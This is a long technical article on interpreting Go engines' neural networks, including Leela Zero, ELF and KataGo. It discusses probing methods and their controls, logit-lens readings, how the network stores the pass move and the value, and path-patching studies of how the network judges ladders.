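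The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so a word that was easy to predict from one was almost always easy to predict from the other. This could mean that imitation and self-play lead to similar concepts. But both sets of probes used the same comments. If reviewers use "pincer" consistently and "up" in many senses, "pincer" will be easier to predict from any network that keeps enough information about the board.

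Patterns were easiest to read from early layers and terms from middle or late ones, with a decline in ELF's final layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers encode high-level abstractions similar to those in human commentary. The result for patterns is expected, because simple rules can compute them from the stones. The result for terms could also arise because later layers are closer to the choice of the next move, and reviewers tend to write about whatever matters for that choice. A late layer might predict the word "cut" because cutting is important at that moment, even if an early layer better records where the possible cuts are.

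### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Reviewers often don't mention an atari or an eye because both they and the player can see it. They also mention things that are not on the board, such as an atari that would have followed a different move. Both habits limit the score of even a perfect detector. For example, suppose that 20% of positions contain an atari, and that reviewers use the word in 10% of those positions and in 1% of the others. An atari is then on the board in 71% of the positions whose comments use the word and in 19% of the rest. A probe that detected atari perfectly, but used no other information to predict the comments, would have an AUC of only 0.76. ELF's score of 0.73 for "atari" could therefore come from a network that represents atari almost perfectly.

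It is also compatible with a network that represents atari poorly. The control word "opponents" had an AUC of 0.85 in the imitation network and 0.89 in ELF, where "pincer" was the only Go term to score higher. Tomlin and colleagues think such words are predictable because they correlate with certain Go concepts. The Go terms could also be predictable because they correlate with something else. "Fuseki", "joseki" and "pincer" have some of the highest scores, and all three come up mostly in the opening, so a probe could predict them fairly well by estimating how many stones are on the board.

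The imitation network may get information about atari directly from the liberty counts in its input, whereas ELF must compute it from the stones. ELF still scores higher for "atari", "eye" and "ko", but this does not show that self-play teaches these concepts better than imitation, because the networks differ in input, architecture and strength as well as in training. Tomlin and colleagues say that the gap is not obviously due to training.

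A linear probe can often find something useful even in a network with random weights, because the layers mix the stones in many arbitrary ways. The Go terms were significantly more predictable from the trained imitation network than from a random network of the same design (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), so training made them easier to predict. But the p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement, and the researchers reported this test only for the imitation network. For ELF, it's unclear how much of the 0.73 for "atari" or "eye" came from training.

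The comments provide very little evidence about life and death. The scores for "alive" and "life" are between 0.62 and 0.67, and the labels don't identify which group the reviewer meant. A comment that says a group is not alive gets the same label as one that says it is.

### How to build a cleaner probe

Liberties are a good place to start because a short program can count them exactly. Each stone's label is the count for its group, say 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 6 and more. A probe for several classes computes one score per class,

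score of class k = w_k · g

and predicts the class with the highest score. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out probes of this form for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In Go, g would be the 256 activations at the stone's own point, so six classes require 1,536 weights, shared across the board. A probe that took in the whole layer would have 92,416 inputs and could do much more of the counting itself.

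The choice of network matters too. Leela Zero or ELF is the better choice for counts up to three, which KataGo receives as input.

The next step is to measure how well the same label can be predicted without the network. The raw input at a single point contains little more than the colour of the stone, so a probe on almost any layer would beat one trained on that input. Since activations in a late layer can depend on the whole board, a fair baseline should also have access to the surrounding stones. A linear baseline will still perform poorly, because whether an empty point is a liberty of a distant stone depends on whether the stones between them connect. A small nonlinear network trained on the raw board is therefore a useful additional baseline. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar check for language models in strategic games. A probe might combine individual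 observations stored by the model instead of reading out a result the model computed, so the study compares the probe with a predictor trained on the observable features of the game.

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. In Go, one could assign a random "liberty count" to every possible arrangement of the 3 by 3 square around a stone, with the same frequencies as the real counts. These labels would be consistent but meaningless. If a probe were right 90% of the time on real counts and 60% on random ones, the difference of 30 points, called selectivity, would be a better measure of what the network represents than the 90%. Another common control shuffles the labels among positions and refits the probe many times, which shows what scores chance alone would produce. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses such shuffles in a study of a language model and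 also compares linear probes with small nonlinear ones on the same activations. For the strategic situation on the board, the AUC in the base model was 0.69 with a linear probe and 0.75 with a nonlinear one, so a linear probe may miss information that is present in a nonlinear form.

Consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical, so all positions from one game should go into the same set, either training or test. Large groups tend to have many liberties, so a probe for liberty counts could score well by estimating group size. To rule this out, the test set should contain groups of equal size with different liberty counts, and pairs of positions in which moving one stone changes the count. The researcher could then test the probe on cyclic groups, which were absent from its training data.

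The literal liberty count may also be the wrong label, since the network may instead track how many moves it takes to capture a group. Fitting a probe to each quantity would show which one the network represents more clearly, provided the test set has enough groups where the two differ. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggested investigating eyes before liberties, because eyes are more clearly present or absent and only need to be counted up to two.

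Life and death is harder because the label depends on best play. KataGo's ownership forecast would be a convenient label, but a probe trained on it would learn KataGo's mistakes too. A solver can provide exact labels for small enclosed positions by searching each one to the end, once with each side moving first. A group is alive if it survives when the opponent moves first, dead if the opponent captures it even when its owner moves first, and unsettled if the result depends on who moves first. Groups whose fate depends on a ko need a separate class. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) similarly used exact solutions to compare KataGo's play in endgame puzzles with perfect play, but it studied KataGo's behaviour, not its activations.

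Even with exact labels, a probe for life and death could rely on a simpler feature. In the two positions below, the top of the diagram is the edge of the board, and White's surrounding stones are safe.

```
O X . . . . X O      O X . . X O
O X X X X X X O      O X . . X O
O O O O O O O O      O X X X X O
                     O O O O O O
```

Both black groups have eight stones, four liberties and four empty points inside. The group on the left is alive because if White plays one of the two middle points, Black plays the other and has two eyes. The group on the right is dead even if Black moves first, because White answers at the diagonally opposite point and Black can't make two eyes. Size, liberties and eye space can't distinguish these groups, so a probe that classifies many such pairs correctly must be using information closer to whether each group is alive or dead.

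### The gap between representing and using a concept

A probe that passes all of these tests shows only that the information is present. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined probes with tests of play to study AlphaZero agents for Hex. In Hex, two players fill cells on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Pieces never leave the board, which makes the game easier to analyse than Go.

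The researchers chose nine patterns that Hex players learn and generated 2,500 boards for each, with and without the pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells of all the boards in the same random way, which preserves the information but makes the patterns meaningless in Hex. The probes did better on the real boards than on the rearranged ones, so the network encoded the patterns. This control wouldn't transfer well to Go, where a rearranged board could contain stones without liberties. For each pattern that helps a player connect, the researchers also built 100 boards on which the engine would lose unless it used the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it used all of these patterns to win.

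The engine did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. A player should never waste a move on one, but the fully trained engine did so in 25% of the tests. The probes were also less accurate for dead cells than for most other patterns, so the network may have represented them only weakly. That could explain the wasted moves, although they look like a case of a network representing a concept without using it, and later papers have cited them that way. Lovering and colleagues add that AlphaZero's training does little to discourage a wasted move that doesn't change who wins.

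During training, the engine's play improved before the probes did. The search found the right moves first, and the network learned to represent the patterns as it learned to predict the search's choices. Good play by a Go engine is likewise weak evidence that its network represents a concept. Lovering and colleagues also didn't test whether the network's errors about a pattern on a particular board led to errors in play on that board. Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention, as in patching studies of ladders. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports interventions on an Othello model. Replacing certain neurons with small decision trees preserved most of the model's accuracy, and removing the neurons harmed specific behaviours.

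The Hex results also complicate the idea that later layers hold more abstract concepts. The same pattern was easiest to read from the final layers when completing it would win immediately, and from the middle layers when it was only useful in the long run. In chess, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that human concepts faded in deeper layers, while Tomlin and colleagues found the opposite for most Go terms. The best layer for a probe therefore seems to depend on the concept, the labels and the network.

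### Go terms and motifs in recent work

There appear to be no published linear-probe studies of KataGo or Leela Zero from 2025 or 2026. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a game engine's activations for a different purpose, feeding those of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero into a language model. This model did better on six chess tasks than an otherwise identical one that received only a text summary of the engine's preferred moves and evaluations. The activations must contain useful information that the summary leaves out, but the comparison doesn't identify it as any particular concept.

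Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested how well LoGos, a language model that recommends moves and explains them in words, recognises Go terms. They fine-tuned it on 9,398 examples that combine comments from Tomlin and colleagues' dataset with rule-based terms and KataGo's win rates. They examined only the model's answers, not its activations.

For the main test, Chen and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In one position, a certain move puts an enemy group in atari. In the other, the group has an extra liberty, so the same move does not. The model gave the right answer for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1% of pairs it called the move an atari in both positions, and in 25.8% it called it an atari in neither. If they had tested only the positions with a real atari, the model would have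 been right 72.7% of the time and might have seemed reasonably competent. A probe for atari could similarly look better than it is, unless its test set contains such pairs.

The model also did worse on larger groups, recognising 69.8% of ataris against two stones but only 58.0% of those against five or more. This may mean that it has trouble tracking connected stones and their liberties. The input format is probably not the main problem. LoGos receives the board as a 19 by 19 array as well as a list of moves, and *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports that adding the array kept its predictions accurate even in games of more than 200 moves.

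The second part of the study concerns sente, a move that the opponent has to answer. An atari is often sente, but not if the opponent gains more by giving up the stones and playing elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had the model estimate the win rate after each of several moves, and counted a preference only if one estimate was above 50% and the other below. In the positions where the extra liberty meant that the move was no longer an atari, KataGo gave the move a win rate of about 5%, compared with 49% for a good alternative. Among clear preferences, the model favored the bad move over the good one in 90.8% of cases when it wrongly called the bad move an atari, and in 50.0% when it didn't. The wrong label may not cause the preference, since the same features of the position could lead the model to both. Only 8.7% of these comparisons showed a clear preference. And since LoGos is a language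 model, its errors are weak evidence of what convolutional networks such as Leela Zero's represent.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) looked for concepts without choosing them in advance. In their method, BinProp, a language model writes short programs, each of which tests whether a position has a particular property, called a motif. BinProp keeps a motif if it holds at least one percentage point more often in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with a better motif. For Go, they used 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions, classified by KataGo's evaluations.

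BinProp explains why one move is better than another by selecting motifs that hold after the better move and not after the worse one. Press and Golubev then test the motifs on new continuations, including some that begin with the better move but lose the advantage later. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions, so a motif that holds everywhere scores 0. In Go, BinProp improved the average score of all eight language models in the study. Claude Fable 5 did best, rising from 0.159 with direct prompting to 0.314 with BinProp. Direct prompting often produced motifs tied to particular points, such as three black stones on a fixed part of the board.

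Several of the motifs resemble concepts that Go players use. One estimates territory from the density of nearby stones, and another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. Press and Golubev used KataGo's evaluations but not its activations, and they state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. A motif about weak groups can predict KataGo's evaluation even if the network computes it in another way.

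Each motif is also a program that labels any position exactly, so researchers could use the motifs as targets for linear probes. They could test the low-liberty motif on Leela Zero without the noise in human comments. But BinProp selects motifs because they separate winning positions from losing ones, and Leela Zero's network already estimates who is winning, so a probe could predict the motif from that estimate alone. To prevent this, researchers would have to compare positions with and without the motif that the network evaluates equally.

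## What Leela Zero's channels and weights store

A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher has chosen to label. In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied Leela Zero without labels. Du used the network's output heads to read its earlier blocks, and examined the weights of those heads. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* covers the largest Leela Zero network, which has 40 residual blocks of 256 channels, but not the search.

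### Move probabilities from every block

In normal use, the policy head receives the activations of the last block. Du passed each block's activations straight to the policy head, which gave 40 sets of move probabilities for every position. This method, called the logit lens, comes from research on language models.

A block's output is rectifier(x + F(x)), and its input x contains no negative numbers because x has already passed through a rectifier. If F(x) were 0 in every later block, x would reach the head unchanged. Du numbers the blocks, or layers, from 0 to 39, so a reading at layer 10 is the output the network would give if its last 29 blocks added nothing.

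The method fits no new weights, so a good reading can't come from a probe that learned the answer itself. A bad reading doesn't prove that the information is missing, because training adjusted the policy head to work only with the last block, and an earlier block might contain the same information in a form that the head can't use.

On the two boards that Du shows, the outline of the position is visible at layer 0. By layer 10, the points with the highest scores are already more or less the most likely moves in the final output. There is still a lot of noise on the rest of the board, and the reading resembles the final output closely only after layer 30. To measure the trend, Du took 50 random positions from real games and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each layer's reading and the final output. If p(m) is the final probability of move m and q(m) is its probability in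 the reading, one form of the divergence is

D = Σ p(m) log(p(m) / q(m))

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose there are only three moves, with final probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. A reading of 40%, 30% and 30% has a divergence of 0.33, although it puts the same move first. A reading of 10%, 80% and 10%, which puts the wrong move first, has a divergence of 1.46. The best moves can therefore stand out at layer 10 while the divergence remains well above zero for another 20 layers. But the divergence doesn't show how often the top move was already right, so the evidence for the observation about layer 10 comes mainly from the two boards.

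Information can cross the whole board by the ninth block, so distance can't explain the long delay. The later blocks may be comparing candidate moves or following connections that wind across the board, but the readings don't show which.

They also don't show whether the moves at each layer are any good. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested this in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine with a 15-layer transformer network. They had the readings play each other. The reading from the input had an Elo rating of 351, the one from layer 10 had 1,082, and the full network had 2,268. The ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers.

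Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network ranked the correct move first but the final output preferred another. When they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. The last layers had replaced correct attacking moves with safer ones. If the same happens in Leela Zero, some late blocks may replace a good move with a worse one. Du's averages can't show this, because they measure only how far each reading is from the final output.

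### Why channels keep their meaning

The readings could only work if early blocks store information in roughly the same places as the last block. Du concludes from this that information about a board point tends to stay at that point, and that information in a channel tends to stay in that channel as successive blocks refine it.

The design doesn't require this. Each block can mix all 256 channels and move information between neighbouring points. But because a block adds its result to its input, information stays in place unless the block removes it. To move a quantity to another channel, the block has to write it there and cancel it in the old one.

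The rectifier makes cancelling easier. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at one point and 5 at another. If the network only added numbers, a block would have to add exactly −3 and −5 to clear the channel. With a rectifier, it can add −10 at both points, because the rectifier turns the resulting −7 and −5 into 0. Du found that channels are sometimes reset in this way partway through the network and then take on a different role. Most of the channels Du looked at kept their role for many layers, and some recorded the positions of each player's stones throughout. Du gives no count of the channels that change, so a channel's role in one layer can't be assumed to hold in the others.

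Channel 166 is the clearest example of a channel that keeps its role. It contains something close to a score for each possible move. Du found it by working backwards from the policy head, where it has one of the largest weights. At layer 0 it is active only on empty points, so it already resembles a list of possible moves. Each value there can depend only on stones within three points, so it can't yet reflect a judgement of the whole board.

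Du compared channel 166 with the final policy at every layer, again on 50 boards. Du fitted one scaling factor per layer, because the size of the scores affects the probabilities the network computes from them. For example, two moves with scores of 1 and 2 get probabilities of 27% and 73%, but with scores of 2 and 4 they get 12% and 88%. To check that the scaling wasn't responsible for the match, Du did the same with the average of all 256 channels, which matched the policy less well. That average is an easy baseline to beat. Du also chose channel 166 for its weights before measuring how well it matched, which is better evidence that the resemblance isn't a coincidence.

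### Where the network stores the pass move

A network can store the score for a move at the point where the move is played, but passing doesn't correspond to any point on the board. Du found where the score for passing comes from by reading the policy head's weights.

The head first combines the 256 channels into two, which Du calls feature 0 and feature 1. Both look like maps of the final move probabilities, but feature 0 is shifted down one row, so the bottom row of the board is missing and there is an extra row at the top. The largest positive contributions come from channel 24 for feature 0 and channel 166 for feature 1. In the last block, channel 24 looks like channel 166 moved down by one row. The channels that count against a move mark illegal moves. The network was never given the rules, and learned to avoid these moves because the search gives them a probability of zero.

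The layer that turns the 722 numbers in these features into the head's outputs has about 261,000 weights, but it does little more than copy. Let f0 and f1 be the two features, with rows numbered from the top. The score of a move in row r and column c is then roughly

score(r, c) = a · f0(r + 1, c) + b · f1(r, c)

where a and b are constants. Reading feature 0 one row lower undoes the shift. For a move in row 19 there is no row 20 to read, so its score has to come from feature 1 alone.

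The top row of feature 0 doesn't correspond to any point on the board, and most of the score for passing comes from there:

score(pass) = Σ w(c) · f0(1, c) + smaller contributions from feature 1

The shift keeps scores for moves on the first line from interfering with the score for passing. A convolution can also produce it easily. A 3 by 3 filter whose only nonzero weight is on the point directly above copies a channel down by one row. At the top edge, the filter reads from outside the board, where every value counts as zero. This leaves the top row empty, and another filter can use it.

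Du could not explain how the network computes whether passing is good, or how this information reaches the top edge. The edge is a somewhat reasonable place to store it, since players use it less than the rest of the board. But they use the corners even less, and it's unclear why the network doesn't store the score there. A commenter on the study suggested giving a network extra space outside the board. If the network learned to store the pass score there, this would support the idea that Leela Zero uses the top edge because it has nowhere better to store the score.

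### A prediction from the weights

The smaller contributions from feature 1 are uneven, with the largest weights in the third row from the bottom. High values in that row should therefore make the network more likely to pass. Feature 1 resembles the move probabilities, so Du tested this prediction by building an artificial position in which the best moves were in that row, then rotating it to get three more positions.

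The four positions are equivalent in Go, and the network gave nearly the same probabilities to the corresponding moves. But in the position whose best moves were in the third row from the bottom, the probability of passing was two to three times as high as in the other three. Nobody would have had much reason to look for this difference without first reading the weights.

The test used only one artificial position, though, and if some other asymmetry in the network had caused the difference, the predicted board would have come out highest one time in four by chance. It also tested only the minor contribution from feature 1. The weights themselves are fairly strong evidence for the top row of feature 0, because the score for passing is by construction a weighted sum of the 722 numbers, but a large weight matters little if the number it multiplies is usually close to zero. A researcher could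 test the top row directly by copying it from a finished game, where passing is right, into an opening position and checking whether the score for passing rises.

The result also shows that symmetrical play doesn't require a symmetrical network. Training on rotated and mirrored copies of each position, as in AlphaGo Zero, rewards matching outputs for equivalent positions, but the network can still compute those outputs differently. A channel that stores something about the top edge may have no counterpart for the other three edges.

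### Who is winning, in two checkerboards

The predicted winner is also a fact about the whole board, and Leela Zero stores it in a less obvious way. The value head combines the 256 channels into a single grid, which Du calls the value board. From its 361 numbers V, the head computes 256 value features h and then the final value v:

h(k) = rectifier(Σ W(k, i) · V(i) + b(k))

v = tanh(Σ u(k) · h(k) + b)

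The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. A value feature can't be negative, so the sign of its weight u(k) determines whether it counts for or against the player to move. Du found that 6 features count for the player to move and 49 count against. The other 201 have weights within 0.0000001 of zero and contribute practically nothing.

Du then checked which points on the value board feed these features. Both sets of features read from points arranged roughly like the squares of one colour on a checkerboard, and one checkerboard is offset from the other by a column. In an idealised form, with + for points that feed the 6 features and - for points that feed the 49, a corner of the value board looks like this:

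```
+ - + - + -
- + - + - +
+ - + - + -
- + - + - +
```

High numbers on the + points raise the network's estimate for the player to move, and high numbers on the - points lower it. One of Du's example positions has a value of −0.938 with White to move, or about a 3% chance of winning for White. The sum before tanh is about −1.72, so the features fed by the - points outweigh the others.

These patterns explain the checkerboards that Du often saw when plotting channels, which could easily be mistaken for noise. No single channel contributes as much to the value as channel 166 does to the moves. The weights that produce the value board are spread more evenly over the 256 channels, though Du could identify the few channels that contribute most.

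The cause of the checkerboards is unknown. Networks that generate images often produce similar patterns, and a 2016 analysis by Odena and colleagues traced them to strided convolutions, which skip points at regular intervals. Other researchers had linked some less regular patterns to layers that keep only the maximum of a small area. Leela Zero has neither kind of layer, and Du knew of no earlier case in a network without them. But David Wu had seen checker-like patterns in an earlier Go network of his own, where a channel that responded to ko fights showed them over the rest of the board. Wu thought they reflected the shapes the channel was sensitive to. That network pooled some channels over the whole board, so it isn't an exact precedent.

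The weights show how the value head reads the two checkerboards, so raising the numbers on the + points would confirm only the head's arithmetic. It is still unknown how the 40 blocks evaluate a position and why they store the result in this pattern. Finding out would require tracing the value back through the blocks, perhaps by patching one channel at a time between a winning and a losing position.

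### A territory map nobody trained

None of these findings shows whether the network estimates territory as a step in predicting the winner, which Du left as an open question. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu replied that it almost certainly does, although it may adjust the estimate for how certain the territory is. He cited as evidence GoNN, a set of experiments he began in 2017, before KataGo.

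The network in question learned only to predict the next move in human games. Its training included neither the winner nor the score, and it had no ownership output of the kind that Wu later gave KataGo. Its policy head computed 16 extra channels, pooled each over the board and used the results to adjust the scores of all moves. Wu plotted these channels just before the pooling and tried to work out what each one did:

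| Number of channels | Where they were active |
|---|---|
| 4 | Areas that indicate the stage of the game: next to stones, within a wide radius of any stone, away from strong or settled groups, and along unfinished borders |
| 5 | Around the last one or two moves, in ways Wu could not explain |
| 1 | Ko fights |
| 4 | Places where a move was urgent, such as near weak groups |
| 2 | Areas controlled by the player to move, and areas controlled by the opponent |

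The last two channels form a rough map of territory. Wu thought that the network used them to judge who was ahead, since a player tends to choose safe moves when ahead and take risks when behind. He also thought this was one reason AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one network for both moves and values. If predicting moves already produces a map of territory, the value head can use it too.

Wu had more evidence about the ko channel. When a player had just taken a ko, the network suggested ko threats far away, and it stopped when there was no ko. Removing the pooled channels also made the network worse at predicting moves early in training. Both results indicate that the pooled channels were useful, but neither tests the two territory channels separately. The interpretation of those two channels depends on Wu's reading of the plots, and he is a strong player who knows what territory looks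 like.

Looking at plots is a good way to find concepts that nobody thought to label, but it can easily mislead. Leela Zero's network produces 10,240 maps for every position, one for each channel in each of its 40 blocks, and some are bound to resemble something familiar. Du found several channels that looked as if they were playing out a ladder but had no causal role in how the network judges ladders.

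A channel could also resemble territory just by mapping nearby stones, because in most positions the points near a player's stones are the ones that player will own. The two differ around dead groups, whose stones are still on the board although the area belongs to the opponent. One of Wu's plots, from a later version of the network, includes a dead white group in the upper right, and the channel marks it as dead. This suggests that the channel does more than map nearby stones, but it is one group in one position. A stronger test would compare the channel with the final owner of each point in many positions with dead groups, then patch the channel to see whether the predicted moves change.

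## How Leela Zero judges ladders

Du also used patching to test how Leela Zero's network judges whether a ladder works. Ladders suit this kind of experiment because adding or removing one distant stone can change which move is right.

The same property makes ladders hard for a convolutional network, because the channels near the chase can't reflect a distant ladder breaker until several blocks have carried the information there.

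Search doesn't easily make up for this. A ladder that crosses the whole board takes about 60 moves to play out, and each visit adds only one position to the tree, so the search needs about 60 visits to follow that single line of play. If the ladder comes up deep inside another variation, only a handful of visits may be available.

People can follow such a long line because almost every move in it is forced. They can also judge most ladders without playing them out. In the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn described a rule of thumb, which is to check for stones on the six diagonals around the ladder's path. Another player, moha, suggested that a network could learn something similar by finding the nearest stone of each colour along neighbouring diagonals and comparing the distances. A network might therefore judge a ladder without doing anything that resembles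 playing out the moves.

### Ladder mistakes in strong engines

The first AlphaGo received the outcome of ladders as input, and AlphaGo Zero, which did not, learned ladders late in training. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured the problem more closely in *ELF OpenGo*. They collected 100 games with ladders that an early version of ELF had played on a public server for Go programs. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder and added its rotations and reflections, for 800 positions in all. They then tested networks from different stages of a new training run on these positions.

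Leela Zero's rate of ladder mistakes fluctuated considerably during training. The rate generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed the same, rose after the researchers reduced it, and then fell again. Leela Zero still made ladder mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally reduced the number of mistakes but did not eliminate them.

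The positions came from games played by an engine of nearly the same design, so they may include more of the ladders that ELF tends to misplay than ordinary games do. The mistake rate is therefore better evidence of how ladder play changed during training than of how often ELF misplays ladders in general.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to learning a general rule for ladders and memorise particular situations instead. The fluctuations fit this explanation, since a general rule should be more stable. But ELF's overall strength also varied during training, and the researchers did not examine the network's activations. Facebook AI (2019) instead emphasised that ladders are difficult because they depend more on looking ahead than many other sequences do.

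An engine can have this weakness and still beat the best human players. The early version of ELF won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, although its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses such as its handling of ladders, and report that the professionals could not keep the advantage.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says that engines can make ladder mistakes even when they search thousands of positions per move, and that KataGo solved the problem with its ladder inputs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF's handling of ladders as an example of imperfections in engines trained like AlphaZero. Players' tests of Leela Zero suggest that a larger network can do much better on ladders without special inputs.

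### Seven Leela Zero networks on one ladder

The Leela Zero project published a long series of networks as training progressed. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela tested seven of them on two positions, with 2,000 visits each. In both positions, White can start a ladder that runs from the lower left toward the upper right. The ladder works in the first position, where White has stones in the upper right corner, and fails in the second, where Black has stones there. The table gives the probability each network gave to starting the ladder in each position, before any search. The last column gives the number of visits the search then spent on this move in the second position, where it is a mistake.

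| Network | Blocks | Probability, ladder works | Probability, ladder fails | Visits, ladder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 |

The first six networks gave the move almost the same probability in both positions, and five of them gave it a slightly higher probability when it was a mistake. They had learned what the start of a ladder looks like, but their move probabilities barely responded to the stones at the far end. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions.

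The three smallest networks still avoided the broken ladder, because the search found a better move. Network 57 needed a little over 500 visits to do so. The three middle networks chose the ladder even after 2,000 visits. Network 116 assigned Black's escape a probability of only 6%, so the search gave it just 34 visits. With so few visits, the search followed the ladder partway and stopped at a position that the network evaluated as 79% for White, before reaching the moves that would have exposed the mistake.

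Moha pointed out that a network can do well by treating every ladder as promising, as long as the search then checks whether it works. This can fail even when the ladder starts in the current position, as the middle networks show. The search must also examine the defender's escape, and a network that rates every ladder as working gives that escape a low probability.

More visits don't always fix such errors. Network 45 did not choose the working ladder even with a million visits, of which about 968,000 went to another move and about 14,000 to the ladder. Evaluations can also stay wrong until a ladder is almost over. Network 91 followed the working ladder almost to the end and still gave Black a 69% chance of winning, then gave White a 100% chance after White's next move.

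The result for the 40-block network depends on a single pair of positions, which differ in the breaker and also in the colour of the stones in the upper left and lower right. Another player, Uberdude, noted that the network might simply have learned that a ladder toward the upper right is good for Black when Black has a stone in that corner. He proposed moving the breaking stones one point at a time until they no longer broke the ladder, to see how sharply the network responded.

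A later network, number 266, still made ladder mistakes, as in a position from Dave Sigaty in xela's thread. White had started a working ladder, and Black broke it with a stone on the far side of the board. The engine replied next to this stone, but that didn't make the ladder work again. The search explored Black's escape only three times in 1.3 million visits. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, White's estimated chance of winning fell within 2,000 visits. KataGo, which has ladder inputs, handled the same position in 252 visits with a 15-block network.

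*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a much larger test, but of other networks. The researchers trained two 10-block networks to predict moves in a million human games. One was convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten. They then froze both networks, added a small output to each, and trained it on about 1.66 million ladders from human games to predict whether the fleeing stones could escape. On 166,500 other ladders, half of which were escapes, the predictions were right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the other.

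These figures probably understate how much information the convolutional network contains. The output ranges from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and the researchers counted any value between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. If the output gave a clear answer for 70% of ladders and was right for 84.5% of those, it would score 59.15%, the same as if it always gave a clear answer but got about two in five wrong. The difference between the networks still suggests that direct connections across the board help. In a 10-block convolutional network, information from the far side of the board arrives only in the last blocks, so few remain for further computation. Leela Zero's 40-block network has about 30 blocks left after that information arrives.

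### Du's ladder boards

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* uses the 40-block network and a more controlled comparison than xela's. Du generated boards in pairs, where both boards show the same start of a ladder but only one has a breaker. The ladder's location, its length so far and the breaker's position vary from pair to pair. Black always attacks and moves next. Fixing the colour loses little, since the network's input separates the stones of the player to move from the opponent's.

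For each board, Du recorded the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy head gives to the move that continues the ladder. Averaged over 50 pairs, this log probability was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The network therefore distinguishes these ladders in a single pass. The stones in the other corners can't explain the difference, although they might in xela's test.

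Du then patched activations from the board with a breaker into the network's run on the board without one. The effect of a patch is the share of the difference between the two boards' log probabilities that it reproduces. For example, an effect of 79.9% on the averages above gives a log probability of

−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88

or a probability of 5.6%.

These percentages depend on measuring changes in probability on a logarithmic scale. A fall from 39.7% to 5.6% covers 79.9% of the distance to 3.4% in logarithms, but 94% in ordinary probabilities. The difference is larger for small effects. An effect of 15.7% in logarithms leaves the move with a probability of 27.0%, which is 35% of the distance in ordinary probabilities. Logarithms are a reasonable choice because the policy head computes scores and exponentiates them to get probabilities, but the percentages don't directly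 measure how much less often the network would choose the move.

### Following paths through the network

Replacing a block's activations changes everything that later blocks compute from them. To find out which route the information takes, Du needed to change what one block receives from another without changing anything else. This is easiest when every block only adds something to a running total. Leela Zero's blocks do this, except that each applies a rectifier after the addition.

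Du solved this by rewriting the block. If x is the input and F(x) is the result of the two convolutions, define

G(x) = rectifier(x + F(x)) − x

The block's output is then exactly x + G(x). Where x + F(x) is positive or zero, G(x) equals F(x). Where it is negative, G(x) equals −x. For example, if x is 3 and F(x) is −5, the output is 0 and G(x) is −3. The network computes the same numbers as before, but the input to the heads is now a sum:

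final channels = x0 + G0(x0) + G1(x1) + … + G39(x39)

Here x0 is the result of the first convolutional layer, and x1 to x39 are the inputs to the later blocks.

Information can go through each block or skip it. A network with three blocks therefore has eight paths, four of which go through the first block. Ordinary patching of the first block affects all four. Path patching can change just one, such as the path from the first block straight to the output. To do this, the researcher replaces the first block's contribution only in the final sum, and the other two blocks still receive their original input.

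A network of 40 blocks has about a trillion paths, so Du tested groups of them. A block's direct effect includes only the path from that block straight to the policy head. Its total effect also includes the paths through later blocks. These effects don't have to add up to 100%, since the blocks are not linear and a change along one path can alter how a block responds to a change along another.

The rewriting would be possible even if each block completely replaced its input. G would then cancel everything that came before, and only the last block would have a direct effect. Du found direct effects in many of Leela Zero's blocks, which suggests that they add to a running total.

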